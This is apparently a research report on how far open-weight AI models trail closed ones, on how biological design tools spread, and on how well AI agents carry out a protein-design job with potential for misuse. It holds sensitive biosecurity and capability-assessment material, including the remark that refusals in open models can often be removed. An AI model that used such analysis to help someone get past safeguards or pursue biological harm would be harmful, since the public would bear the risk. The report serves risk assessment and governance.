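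Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 uses a different method and puts the average lag at four months. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time between the two dates. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch AI recalculated them many times, each time from a random redraw of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

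The 5% rule is generous to open models. If Epoch AI had required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so on a strict comparison Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Under the 5% rule, it can also count as level with newer, slightly better closed models, which shortens the lag.

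A rough check gives a figure closer to the strict one. During those months the best closed model was on average 8 points ahead of the best open one. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. So the time needed to make up the difference is

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

The increase in Epoch AI's estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, and four months is well within the first estimate's interval.

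A person who can download a model may still be unable to run it. Beam, an open model that Reflection AI released in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters. It uses only about 23 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, which reduces the computation needed, but the machine must still hold all of them in memory. At one gigabyte per billion parameters, that takes about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. People without such a machine must rent one or wait for a smaller model of equal ability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

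### Why the lag differs from one ability to another

Apart from general ability, the lag between frontier and open-weight models has been measured most often in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

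The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI has fewer long tests like this one, so it treats the result as weaker evidence. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, the lag would probably also be longer for other work with many steps, including scientific work.

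The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same open model in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, and its cyber ability on par with a closed model from four months earlier.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 to 3.5 |
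| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 (6 by the strict rule) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI found a longer lag for cyber skills than for general ability, while CAISI found a shorter one, so these figures don't show that some abilities always lag more than others. Some of the difference must come from the choice of tests, the rule for ties and the month of measurement. The month could matter because in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figure could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Epoch AI's longer cyber lag in October may mean that open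 models have been slow to do so.

Open models probably also catch up faster in some fields than in others. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, points out that programmers have put huge amounts of code online, where any developer can train on it, while more of the useful data in specialised fields such as law and healthcare is private. He also describes a market in training environments, which are practice settings where a model attempts tasks and a program marks the results. The richest American companies pay very large sums for new environments, and their followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If he is right, open models catch up fastest on tasks the whole industry has worked on for a while, and lag most where the leaders have only recently begun to spend money.

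On this account, open models could catch up either quickly or slowly in biology. Much of what a novice would need to learn is in published papers, which every developer can use. But advice on why an experiment failed depends more on experience that few people write down, and companies own much of the best data. Helping someone in the lab may also mean interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment. The seven-month lag on furniture assembly, a test built on 60 photographs, suggests that open models may be somewhat further behind at interpreting photographs, though it is only one test and did not involve laboratory work.

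### What the tests miss

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, as the LessWrong comparison of public and private tests suggested. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 support this. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a test of translating programs into other languages that CAISI keeps private, it scored 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, had rated the model's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

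PortBench is also harder than SWE-Bench Verified, and harder tests separate good models from very good ones more clearly, so tuning to public tests may explain only part of the difference. Lambert thinks the leading Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models, but he calls it naive to attribute their success to that. When GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026 and seemed to match the leading public American models, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offered the simpler explanation that Z.ai is very good at its work.

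This problem may be smaller in biology, because developers have less reason to train for biology tests than for coding tests. High coding scores attract customers, but few companies would advertise a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

Published lags also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or competitive reasons. Its data list Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" as unreleased, with no score on the index. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The published lag is four months, but the open model came seven months after the company finished its own.

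The developer and any government that tests the model before its release have seven months to prepare, while everyone else has four. If companies began to hold back their best models for longer, the lag measured from when a model first exists would grow, but open models might still reach a dangerous level just as soon.

Missing scores can also bias the estimate the other way. In October 2025, several strong open models still had too few test results to be placed on the index, and Epoch AI warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was.

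### A lag for biology

The published data do not support a reliable estimate of the lag for biology. AISI states that its cyber results allow no conclusions about other abilities, and Epoch AI has published no estimate for biology. The best source for making an estimate is SecureBio's public dashboard, which shows how models perform on its biology tests. SecureBio computes the dashboard's Bio Capabilities Index by the same method as Epoch AI's index, so a researcher could repeat Epoch AI's calculation on it. When announcing the dashboard, SecureBio reported that frontier models have overtaken human experts and are still improving, but it did not estimate the lag.

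Comparing scores from separate reports gives a rough estimate of the gap between closed and open models. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 shortly before its release. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gave results on the same tests for thirteen open models. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* also includes older scores of closed models on the virology test. The virology and molecular biology tests have questions about practical laboratory work, and a third test covers human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one.

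| Test and score to match | Closed model and its release | Open model and its release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, 48% | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | 5 months |
| Virology, 52% | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | 1 day |
| Molecular biology, 56% | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | Kimi K3, end of July 2026 (announced date) | About 3 months |
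| Human pathogens, 65% | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | None of the thirteen by November 2026 (best: 61%) | More than 6 months |

Estimates of the delay range from one day to more than six months, and none is reliable. The two organisations that ran the tests used different methods. SecureBio averaged at least ten runs per test, while Reflection AI used three and limited answer length. Their virology scores may also cover different questions, because SecureBio's 52% is for the full test, which includes images, and it scores the text-only questions separately. Models that neither organisation tested may have passed the same scores earlier, which could change either date.

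Refusals make the comparison even less certain. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, refused more than half the questions on the molecular biology test but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If it counts as the first closed model to pass 56%, the lag is fourteen months instead of three, although the questions it answered may have been the easier ones. Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers on these three tests, so some of the four-point shortfall on human pathogens could come from refusals, which users of an open model can often remove, rather than a lack of knowledge.

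*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for RAND (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many tasks in these benchmarks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks. A task that nearly all models, old and new, can do will show no lag even when one exists, so a good estimate would use only the tasks that still separate the models.

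None of this suggests that biology lags far more than other fields, and several months seems a reasonable working assumption for the lag. But these numbers are also consistent with a lag of two months or ten.

The lag also matters less for abilities that open models already have. Expert biologists, answering questions matched to their own specialities, had a median score below 33% on the molecular biology test. All thirteen open models scored higher, the lowest at 43%. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has been free for anyone to download since August 2025. If the worry is a model that answers routine laboratory questions better than a typical expert, open models reached that point more than a year ago. Reflection AI cautions that the test shows neither that a model can complete a laboratory procedure nor that it makes a person better at one.

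### What could lengthen the lag or shorten it

Chinese companies made most of the leading open models, and they depend partly on American chips. Many had used Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing any. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

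If the time between releases of the best open models went from six months to twelve, their average lag behind the frontier would rise by only three months, from about four to about seven. An open model falls steadily further behind until the next release, so the average lag is roughly the lag on release day plus half the time between releases. This estimate assumes that no other company fills the gap and that each new model is as close to the frontier on its release day as before. The second assumption may not hold, since a company with fewer chips might also produce weaker models, which would lengthen the lag further.

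However, Chinese developers have done well with much less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and that GPT-5 took about eleven times as many, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores two points lower on the index.

The lag would also lengthen if companies stopped publishing their models' weights. Alibaba, another Chinese developer of open models, offered Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026 only through its own service. Meta, which makes the open Llama models, did the same with Muse Spark in April 2026. But Reflection AI counts Alibaba's later Qwen 3.8 Max among the open models it tested. A few companies make nearly all the open models near the frontier, so the lag could grow by months if two or three of them stopped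 publishing weights.

Distillation helps developers catch up with stronger models. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. The Business Times lists a crackdown on distillation among the threats to Chinese developers. Lambert thinks people overrate distillation, and that discounted training environments also explain a good deal of the followers' progress. If so, a crackdown would slow the followers less than its supporters hope. Distillation should help less with dangerous biology than with coding, because a developer cannot copy answers that the stronger model refuses to give.

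More companies outside China are now publishing weights. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, compared with 85% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) also reports that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests. Reflection AI's Beam came eighth of the thirteen open models in molecular biology.

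Only the best open model at a given time counts towards the lag, so releases like Ergo and Beam do not shorten it. But they do limit how much the lag could grow if Chinese companies fell behind or stopped releasing open models. They may also make further releases easier to justify. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means in part that the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open models. By that standard, each release raises the level of capability that the next developer's model can match without being counted as an added danger.

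## Whether biological design tools spread in the same way

Biological design tools (BDTs) mostly spread in the opposite order from chatbots. A chatbot company usually sells access to its newest model for months before anyone can download an equally capable one. A university group tends to put its newest BDT online when it publishes the paper, so every specialist can download it that day, but few people outside the field ever run it. Exceptions matter more than they used to, because some of the best recent tools belong to companies that keep them for their own use.

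### From a journal paper to a web page

Most BDTs begin as academic research. A group trains a model, describes it in a paper and posts some or all of the code. Other groups then try it on their own problems. Academics gain credit when others use their work, so they have a reason to make their tools easy to use.

The next stage is reuse, often by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, specialised dataset. For example, a laboratory might want a washing-powder enzyme that keeps working in hot water, but have measured how well only a few hundred versions of the enzyme survive heat. That is too little data to teach a new model about proteins in general, so the laboratory downloads a model already trained on millions of protein sequences and fine-tunes it on its own measurements. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey of AI in biology, 253, or about one in five,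 were built from someone else's model. A single protein model, ESM-2, was the starting point for 58 of them, and the next three most popular accounted for 29 more. A widely used BDT therefore spreads partly through the models built from it, which a count of its own users would miss.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that web services tend to come last, though their number is growing. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a researcher can now use leading protein-engineering models from a browser. Users of such a service don't have to install anything, but they still have to decide what to ask for and whether the answer makes sense.

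Offering a biological design tool as a web service gives its owner the same kind of control that a chatbot company has, but only over people who use that service. If the tool was already public, copies downloaded earlier are still in circulation.

### Two counts of openness

Epoch AI's survey, which Atanasov, Zanichelli and Denain published in April 2026, is the largest count of how much developers share. The team searched three academic databases and found about 34,000 papers. A language model screened the abstracts and then the full texts, and removed papers that did not describe the training of a relevant AI model. A second language model extracted details such as the model's size, data and availability from the remaining papers. Researchers checked every field by hand for 72 models they considered notable, but relied on the language model for most of the record for the other 1,124.

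The code for running the model is public for 58% of the models, and the weights are public for 23%. Developers also shared the training code for 28% and the training data for 46%. One model can count toward several of these percentages.

The difference between 58% and 23% matters because someone who has only the code, without the weights, must train the model before using it. Training a large language model would cost millions of dollars, but a research group can often afford to train a small BDT if the data is public. So the 23% probably understates how many of these tools a skilled group could use. Someone who has never trained a model may not be able to use even published weights.

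The survey covers only models described in papers, and Epoch AI says it has little insight into what drug and biotechnology companies build for themselves. It also left out about 165 papers that the team would have had to buy individually. Because the language model read the papers and not the code repositories, it may have missed weights that developers posted without mentioning them in the paper. The survey also counts each model once, no matter how many people use it.

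Some of industry's prominence among the survey's 72 notable models reflects chatbots rather than BDTs. Companies are far more prominent in this group than in the whole database, and Epoch AI takes this to suggest that the most influential models tend to come from industry. But the group includes frontier language models such as GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's percentages imply that the database holds about 22 of these, which would be nearly a third of the notable group if all of them are in it. They barely affect the openness figures, since they make up less than 2% of the whole database.

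The Global Risk Index, which Webster, Moulange and colleagues compiled in 2025, covers far fewer tools in more depth. They chose its 57 tools from about 1,100 they had found in 76 countries, in eight categories such as protein engineering and vaccine design. They rated each tool on the abilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the ratings into one score. According to RAND, 13 tools were "Red", the category of highest concern, and 15 were "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

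Open tools look much more common in the Index than in Epoch AI's survey. Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component, and that 61.5% of the tools of highest concern were fully open source.

| | Epoch AI's survey | Global Risk Index |
|---|---|---|
| Models or tools | 1,196 | 57 |
| Selection | Every relevant model found in papers since September 2024 | State-of-the-art tools from a pool of about 1,100 |
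| Who judged | Mostly a language model | Expert reviewers |
| Some openness | 58% have public code for running them | 82.5% have at least one open-source component |
| Greater openness | 23% have public weights | 61.5% of the 13 "Red" tools are fully open source |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of tools. Epoch AI's survey includes many little-known models whose makers may have posted nothing, while the Index looked for leading tools, and an academic tool rarely becomes a leading one unless other people can use it. The measures also differ. A tool with public code and secret weights would count towards the Index's 82.5%, because it has an open-source component, but not towards Epoch AI's 23%. The nearest equivalent in Epoch AI's survey is the 58%, and the remaining difference is not large.

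The 61.5% figure is also very imprecise because it represents only eight of 13 tools. Judging one tool differently would change it by nearly eight percentage points. Even if the 13 were a random sample of dangerous tools, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 86%. They were not a random sample, and availability counted towards the score, so a closed tool was less likely to be rated "Red" than an open tool with the same abilities. This raises the open share of that category.

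The finding of no correlation avoids this last problem because it compares the tools' dangerous abilities with their accessibility before the two are combined. But it is based on only 57 tools, and in a sample that small, a correlation weaker than about 0.26 (where 1 is a perfect match) would not be statistically significant. The Index could easily have missed a slight tendency among developers to hold back their more dangerous tools more often than others, though it would probably have detected a general practice of doing so. Outsiders cannot check either result because the Index does not name the tools, which Manlangit and colleagues take to be a deliberate precaution against misuse.

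### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

AlphaFold 3 is the most instructive exception to immediate openness, because its developer held it back and others then copied it. AlphaFold 2 had been open source. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code, more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, according to *AlphaFold 3 Angst* in the trade magazine GEN. DeepMind later released the code and weights for non-commercial use only.

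People disagreed at the time about whether biosecurity could justify the restriction. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from a society of American biochemists, argued that this justification was inconsistent with DeepMind's own record. The company had earlier published the code of AlphaMissense, a model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, withholding only certain parts to prevent unsafe uses. By that precedent, it could have shared most of AlphaFold 3 and withheld only some parts.

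The restriction prompted other groups to build their own versions. In November 2024, about six months after the *Nature* paper, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* announced that the team was publishing the weights, the training data and the code for training and running the model, under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose, including commercial ones.

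Building Boltz-1 took about a dozen people, a tiny effort by the standards of frontier language models. The work took four months, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. Righetti and colleagues credit three graduate students, which slightly understates the effort. MIT News names two graduate students as the lead developers, alongside a research affiliate and two professors. The Jameel Clinic's announcement lists eleven people, and the technical report, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025), has thirteen authors. The US Department of Energy and a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics, helped with computing.

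How closely Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3 depends on the test. The announcement compared Boltz-1 with Chai-1, another group's earlier copy of AlphaFold 3, rather than with AlphaFold 3 itself. Its argument was that a model as good as Chai-1 must be as good as the original. On structures from CASP15, a contest in which teams predict structures before seeing the experimental results, Boltz-1 acceptably predicted how two proteins fit together in 83% of cases, compared with 76% for Chai-1.

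Later comparisons still place the open models behind AlphaFold 3. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction*, from July 2026, describes Boltz-1's successor, Boltz-2, as more accurate than Boltz-1 but slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3. The gap is wider for antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets. A June 2026 review, *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens*, cites a benchmark in which AlphaFold 3 acceptably predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases, significantly more than the other models. So outsiders came close to AlphaFold 3 within six months, but two years later they had not fully caught up on one of the hardest tasks.

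Open-weight language models also take about six months to match closed ones. This similarity may not mean much, because the MIT team had advantages that a chatbot company's rivals lack. DeepMind had published its method, and the team started from the same approach. The training data came from a public archive, and a university could afford the computing with some outside help. A company could stay ahead for much longer if it trained a BDT on private data and never published a description of it.

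### How many people use them

Nobody publishes a count of the people who run BDTs. The best available figures are for AlphaFold, and most of them measure something easier than running a model. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) counts three million users of the AlphaFold database, who need only look up finished predictions. By the end of 2025, nearly 800,000 scientists had worked on the more than 200,000 studies that used AlphaFold directly or indirectly.

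ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users a week, about 400 times the three million people who have used the AlphaFold database since it opened in 2021. The true gap is larger, because the database total includes people who looked up one protein in 2022, while the ChatGPT figure covers a single week. AlphaFold is also the best known of these tools, so nearly all the others must have far fewer users.

The number of structural biologists gives a rough idea of how many people might run a structure-prediction tool themselves. *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)* states that at least 60,000 of them have contributed to the Protein Data Bank, the archive used to train AlphaFold. If each of them ran a biological design tool, there would still be 20,000 weekly ChatGPT users for each one. The real number of users could be several times higher or lower, because some of these contributors surely don't run such tools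 and many computational biologists who have never added a structure to the archive surely do.

Download and citation counts would not show how widely biological design tools are used. One download can serve a whole laboratory or never be opened, and automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. A paper may cite a tool without using it. These counts also don't measure how many people can get a sound result from a given tool without help, which would be the most useful number for judging misuse.

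If one person in ten million wants to cause mass harm with a pathogen, as in the earlier illustration, there would be about 120 such people among ChatGPT's weekly users. Among everyone who has ever used the AlphaFold database, the expected number would be 0.3, and among 60,000 structural biologists it would be 0.006. The number of users therefore can't be what makes BDTs dangerous in their present form.

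### Cheap computing and scarce data

Computing power limits progress in BDTs much less than in language models. Epoch AI could find or estimate the computation used in training for only a small subset of the models it covered. The figures ranged from about 10¹⁷ operations, roughly what one graphics chip can do in a day, to about 10²⁴. The largest training runs in biology were about a hundred times smaller than those for frontier language models. Epoch AI concludes that the amount and quality of data hold back progress more than computing power does.

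The data behind a biological design tool can cost far more than its training. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost $1 million to train, and that the Protein Data Bank, which supplied its training data, cost $12 billion, or 12,000 times as much. *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, a 2017 paper by the archive's managers, puts the cost of replacing the contents at more than $13 billion. The archive held nearly 200,000 structures in 2022, so each one cost at least $65,000 on average, and probably more, since the archive held fewer when the managers made their estimate.

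But nobody has to spend that money again to copy AlphaFold, because the archive is free. The cost of collecting data therefore limits progress more than it limits the spread of existing tools. A small team can reproduce a leading tool in months if the data is already public, as the MIT team did. But even a richer or cleverer team may not get much further than a poor one if nobody has collected the data it needs.

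Free data also takes skill to use. Thousands of biologists contributed the entries in the Protein Data Bank over seventy years, and the entries are often ambiguous or inconsistent with one another. Jeremy Wohlwend, who led the work on Boltz-1 with Gabriele Corso, told MIT News that he spent many long nights working with the data, because much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the field and "there are no shortcuts".

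The models also show signs of a data shortage. The June 2026 review describes experiments in which researchers altered the place where a molecule binds to a protein and found that AlphaFold 3 relied too much on memorized training examples. AI models also failed for years at predicting how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, an important task in drug design. *Boltz-2*, the 2025 paper on Boltz-1's successor, calls finding suitable training data for this task a known barrier. The developers credit their progress on the task partly to more careful data selection.

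Companies increasingly deal with the shortage by collecting their own data. Teran reports that Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, attributes large gains in its newest drug-design system to unpublished data and methods. Isomorphic Labs and another company, Nabla, give outsiders no access to their latest models. Even the makers of Boltz, a leading open project, have agreements with Pfizer to train models on the drug company's private data. Other projects still share everything, and the OpenFold consortium released all of its training data, but Teran does not think this reflects where the field is going.

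If the trend continues, the best BDTs will be closed, and open ones will fall behind by an amount outsiders can't measure. That might limit misuse, but Teran points out that it would also make it harder to know what the private models can do, and so harder to govern them.

Righetti and colleagues consider it unclear whether a dangerous ability would need new data about pathogens. If it would, whoever decides to publish such a dataset will have more influence over the spread of that ability than whoever publishes a model. An August 2026 report by the think tank RAND recommends protecting biological datasets as well as tools, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

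### Whether larger models are better

Developers of BDTs also tried using more computing power and more data, which had worked for language models. Villalobos and Atanasov, who analysed more than 360 biological models for Epoch AI in 2025, found that the computing power and datasets used to train them grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading biological models is still rising two- to fourfold a year.

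According to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, larger models do not consistently outperform smaller ones in several classes of biological model, and experts suspect that a lack of data is the reason. Teran describes a November 2025 benchmarking study in which general DNA models were worse than single-purpose tools at predicting gene activity and at identifying which mutations change it, although fine-tuning might close the gap.

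The main evidence on the other side is Evo 2, a general model of DNA with 40 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life, leaving out viruses that infect humans. In 2025, researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 (about 6%) produced working viruses. These large general models can therefore design whole working genomes, which is a different kind of achievement from designing a single protein.

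Opinions differ on how much the result shows. The forum post describes several of the viruses as different enough from known ones to plausibly count as new species. Chan and colleagues cite later work which found that Evo 2's working designs stay within a narrow range of known sequences, and other studies which found that its longer sequences fail to reproduce important features of real genomes. They also report that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The experiment also cannot show whether model size mattered, because it did not compare Evo 2 with a smaller model trained on the same data.

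The evidence so far suggests that a larger model may make new kinds of task possible, while a small model with the right data often does better on a particular task. That conclusion could change quickly because most of the comparisons concern prediction rather than design. Training models of different sizes on the same data and testing them on the same harmless design tasks would show the effect of size much more clearly. The forum post lists the effect of data among the questions that experiments could answer soon.

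How BDTs spread depends partly on whether large models outperform small ones. As long as small models do about as well, a modest laboratory anywhere can produce a leading tool. The Index's 57 tools came from 24 countries, and Zakaria reports that most of them had appeared within the previous 18 months. Falling computing costs, which greatly help chatbot abilities spread, make little difference to tools that are already cheap to train and run. If large models began to perform reliably better, the leading developers would probably be fewer and richer, and they would have more to lose by giving their work away. BDTs would then spread in a way much closer to how chatbots do.

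### Open at once, used by few

A new chatbot ability is usually available only in closed models for some months, and governments and other developers can use that time to assess it.

An open BDT has no such interval. Outsiders usually can't examine it until everyone can download it, so a review like the Global Risk Index can identify a worrying tool only after it has spread. An assessment before release would have to come from the developers, and Epoch AI found a documented one for only 2.5% of the models in its survey, most of them frontier language models. AlphaFold 3 had an interval of about six months for most purposes, because DeepMind chose to create one.

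However, a new BDT reaches only some thousands of specialists, most of whom could already do something similar with the previous version. A chatbot company can change what a billion people are able to do by updating its model overnight. At least while BDTs remain hard to use, their spread fits Halstead's concern about a few capable people rather than the argument from large numbers of users.

That condition may not last, and the number of users could then rise much faster than the tools improve. Hundreds of BDTs are already on computers around the world, whereas a new chatbot ability has to be developed before anyone can misuse it. Better web pages, or AI agents that run the tools for people, would make many BDTs usable at about the same time, including some that their developers felt safe publishing because so few people knew how to use them.

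## Whether AI agents make the specialised tools usable by non-experts

AI agents can already do much of the computer work that has limited biological design tools (BDTs) to specialists. They are less reliable on tasks that require knowledge of a particular protein. But nearly all the evidence comes from agents working alone, and hardly anyone has measured how much working with one helps a non-expert.

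### What a specialist knows how to do

Suppose that nobody in the laboratory with the washing-powder enzyme has ever used a BDT. They want a version of the enzyme that survives hot water, and they have to get four things right:

- Choosing a tool. One tool predicts a protein's shape and another proposes new sequences for a given shape, and their names seldom make clear which does what.
- Preparing the input. A structure file from a public archive may contain stray molecules or lack part of the protein. A tool may accept a bad file and return a useless answer.
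- Running the software. Somebody has to install it, choose the settings and work out what the error messages mean.
- Judging the output. The tool may return a hundred sequences, each with a score. A high score doesn't prove that the enzyme works, and somebody has to check that the parts that do the chemistry are still there.

A good web page handles most of the third task and some of the second. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that many tools have no convenient interface. Even when a tool has one, newcomers can get stuck on settings, data formats and errors.

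With a chat interface, the user can state the goal in ordinary words and leave a language model to choose the tool and its inputs. An ordinary chatbot explains each step for the user to carry out, whereas an agent carries out the steps itself. Most of this work is ordinary programming, in which the agent reads the tool's instructions, writes a script, runs it, reads the error message and tries again.

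NTI reports that coding agents have opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. Many of them presumably know biology and lack only computing skills. Teran adds that some companies' policies are slowing public access to agents that use biological AI tools.

Experts can also pass on what they know through an agent. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, explains that designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, requires an understanding of the target, structural modelling and a fast-changing set of tools. The designer then spends days managing software and computers. To find out how much of this an agent could supply, Shanehsazzadeh wrote the working knowledge of such a project into a single prompt. Anyone can copy a prompt, so if this approach works well, many people could use knowledge that one expert wrote down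 once.

### SecureBio's test of fifteen models

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, September 2026), published by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is the most detailed test of the whole process. It tested 15 language models on a protein-design job with potential for misuse, and the paper withholds the job's hazardous details. The models had to plan the whole job in one task and carry it out in eight others. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a score between 0 and 1.

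Seven models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every task, so the test does not measure what they can do. Among the other eight models, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro earned a perfect score at least once on each of the eight execution tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on seven of them.

The table gives the share of attempts that earned a perfect score and groups the eight execution tasks by the skill they need. The open-weight column shows the best result from any of the four open models on each task.

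| Skill | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Best open-weight | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and preparing data (two tasks) | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.8 and 0.9 | Not tested |
| Choosing tools (two tasks) | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | Not tested |
| Applying knowledge of the protein (two tasks) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.0 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.0 | Not tested |
| Running a design tool | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
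| Judging the results | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two best models never failed to choose a suitable tool or prepare the data. They did worst on tasks that required knowledge of the protein itself, such as which parts must not change. They judged designs well, but on a narrow task in which they had to pick the best three of eight finished designs. A user with a real project would also have to decide whether any of the designs was worth making.

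Eleven human experts, each with a doctorate or at least five years' equivalent experience, attempted three of the nine tasks without AI. With partial credit included, they averaged 0.86 at running the tool, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and higher than Gemini's 0.76. They averaged 0.70 at judging the results, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 for the two models, and 0.55 at planning, compared with 0.88 for both models. But the experts had only an hour to write their plans, and a language model graded them against a checklist that rewards completeness, so the models may have scored higher at planning partly because they can write more in a short time.

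Experience with the tools seemed to matter a good deal. The seven experts who had used such tools before scored an average of 0.94 at running one, and the other four averaged 0.72. With so few people, chance could explain the difference. If the difference is real, an agent might be able to close it, since those four already knew the biology.

The open-weight models did worse mostly because they were poor agents. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before using any tool. When Cai and colleagues excluded those attempts, the two models averaged 0.96 and 0.97 at running the design tool, better than the experts. Only a few attempts remained, but the result suggests that the models' main weakness was stopping too early, which AI companies are working to fix for every kind of task.

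### What a 2.7% success rate means

Cai and colleagues suggest estimating a model's chance of completing the whole job by multiplying its success rates on the eight execution tasks. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded every time on four of them, so only its rates on the other four affect the result:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027.

About one full run in 37 would therefore succeed, or 2.7%.

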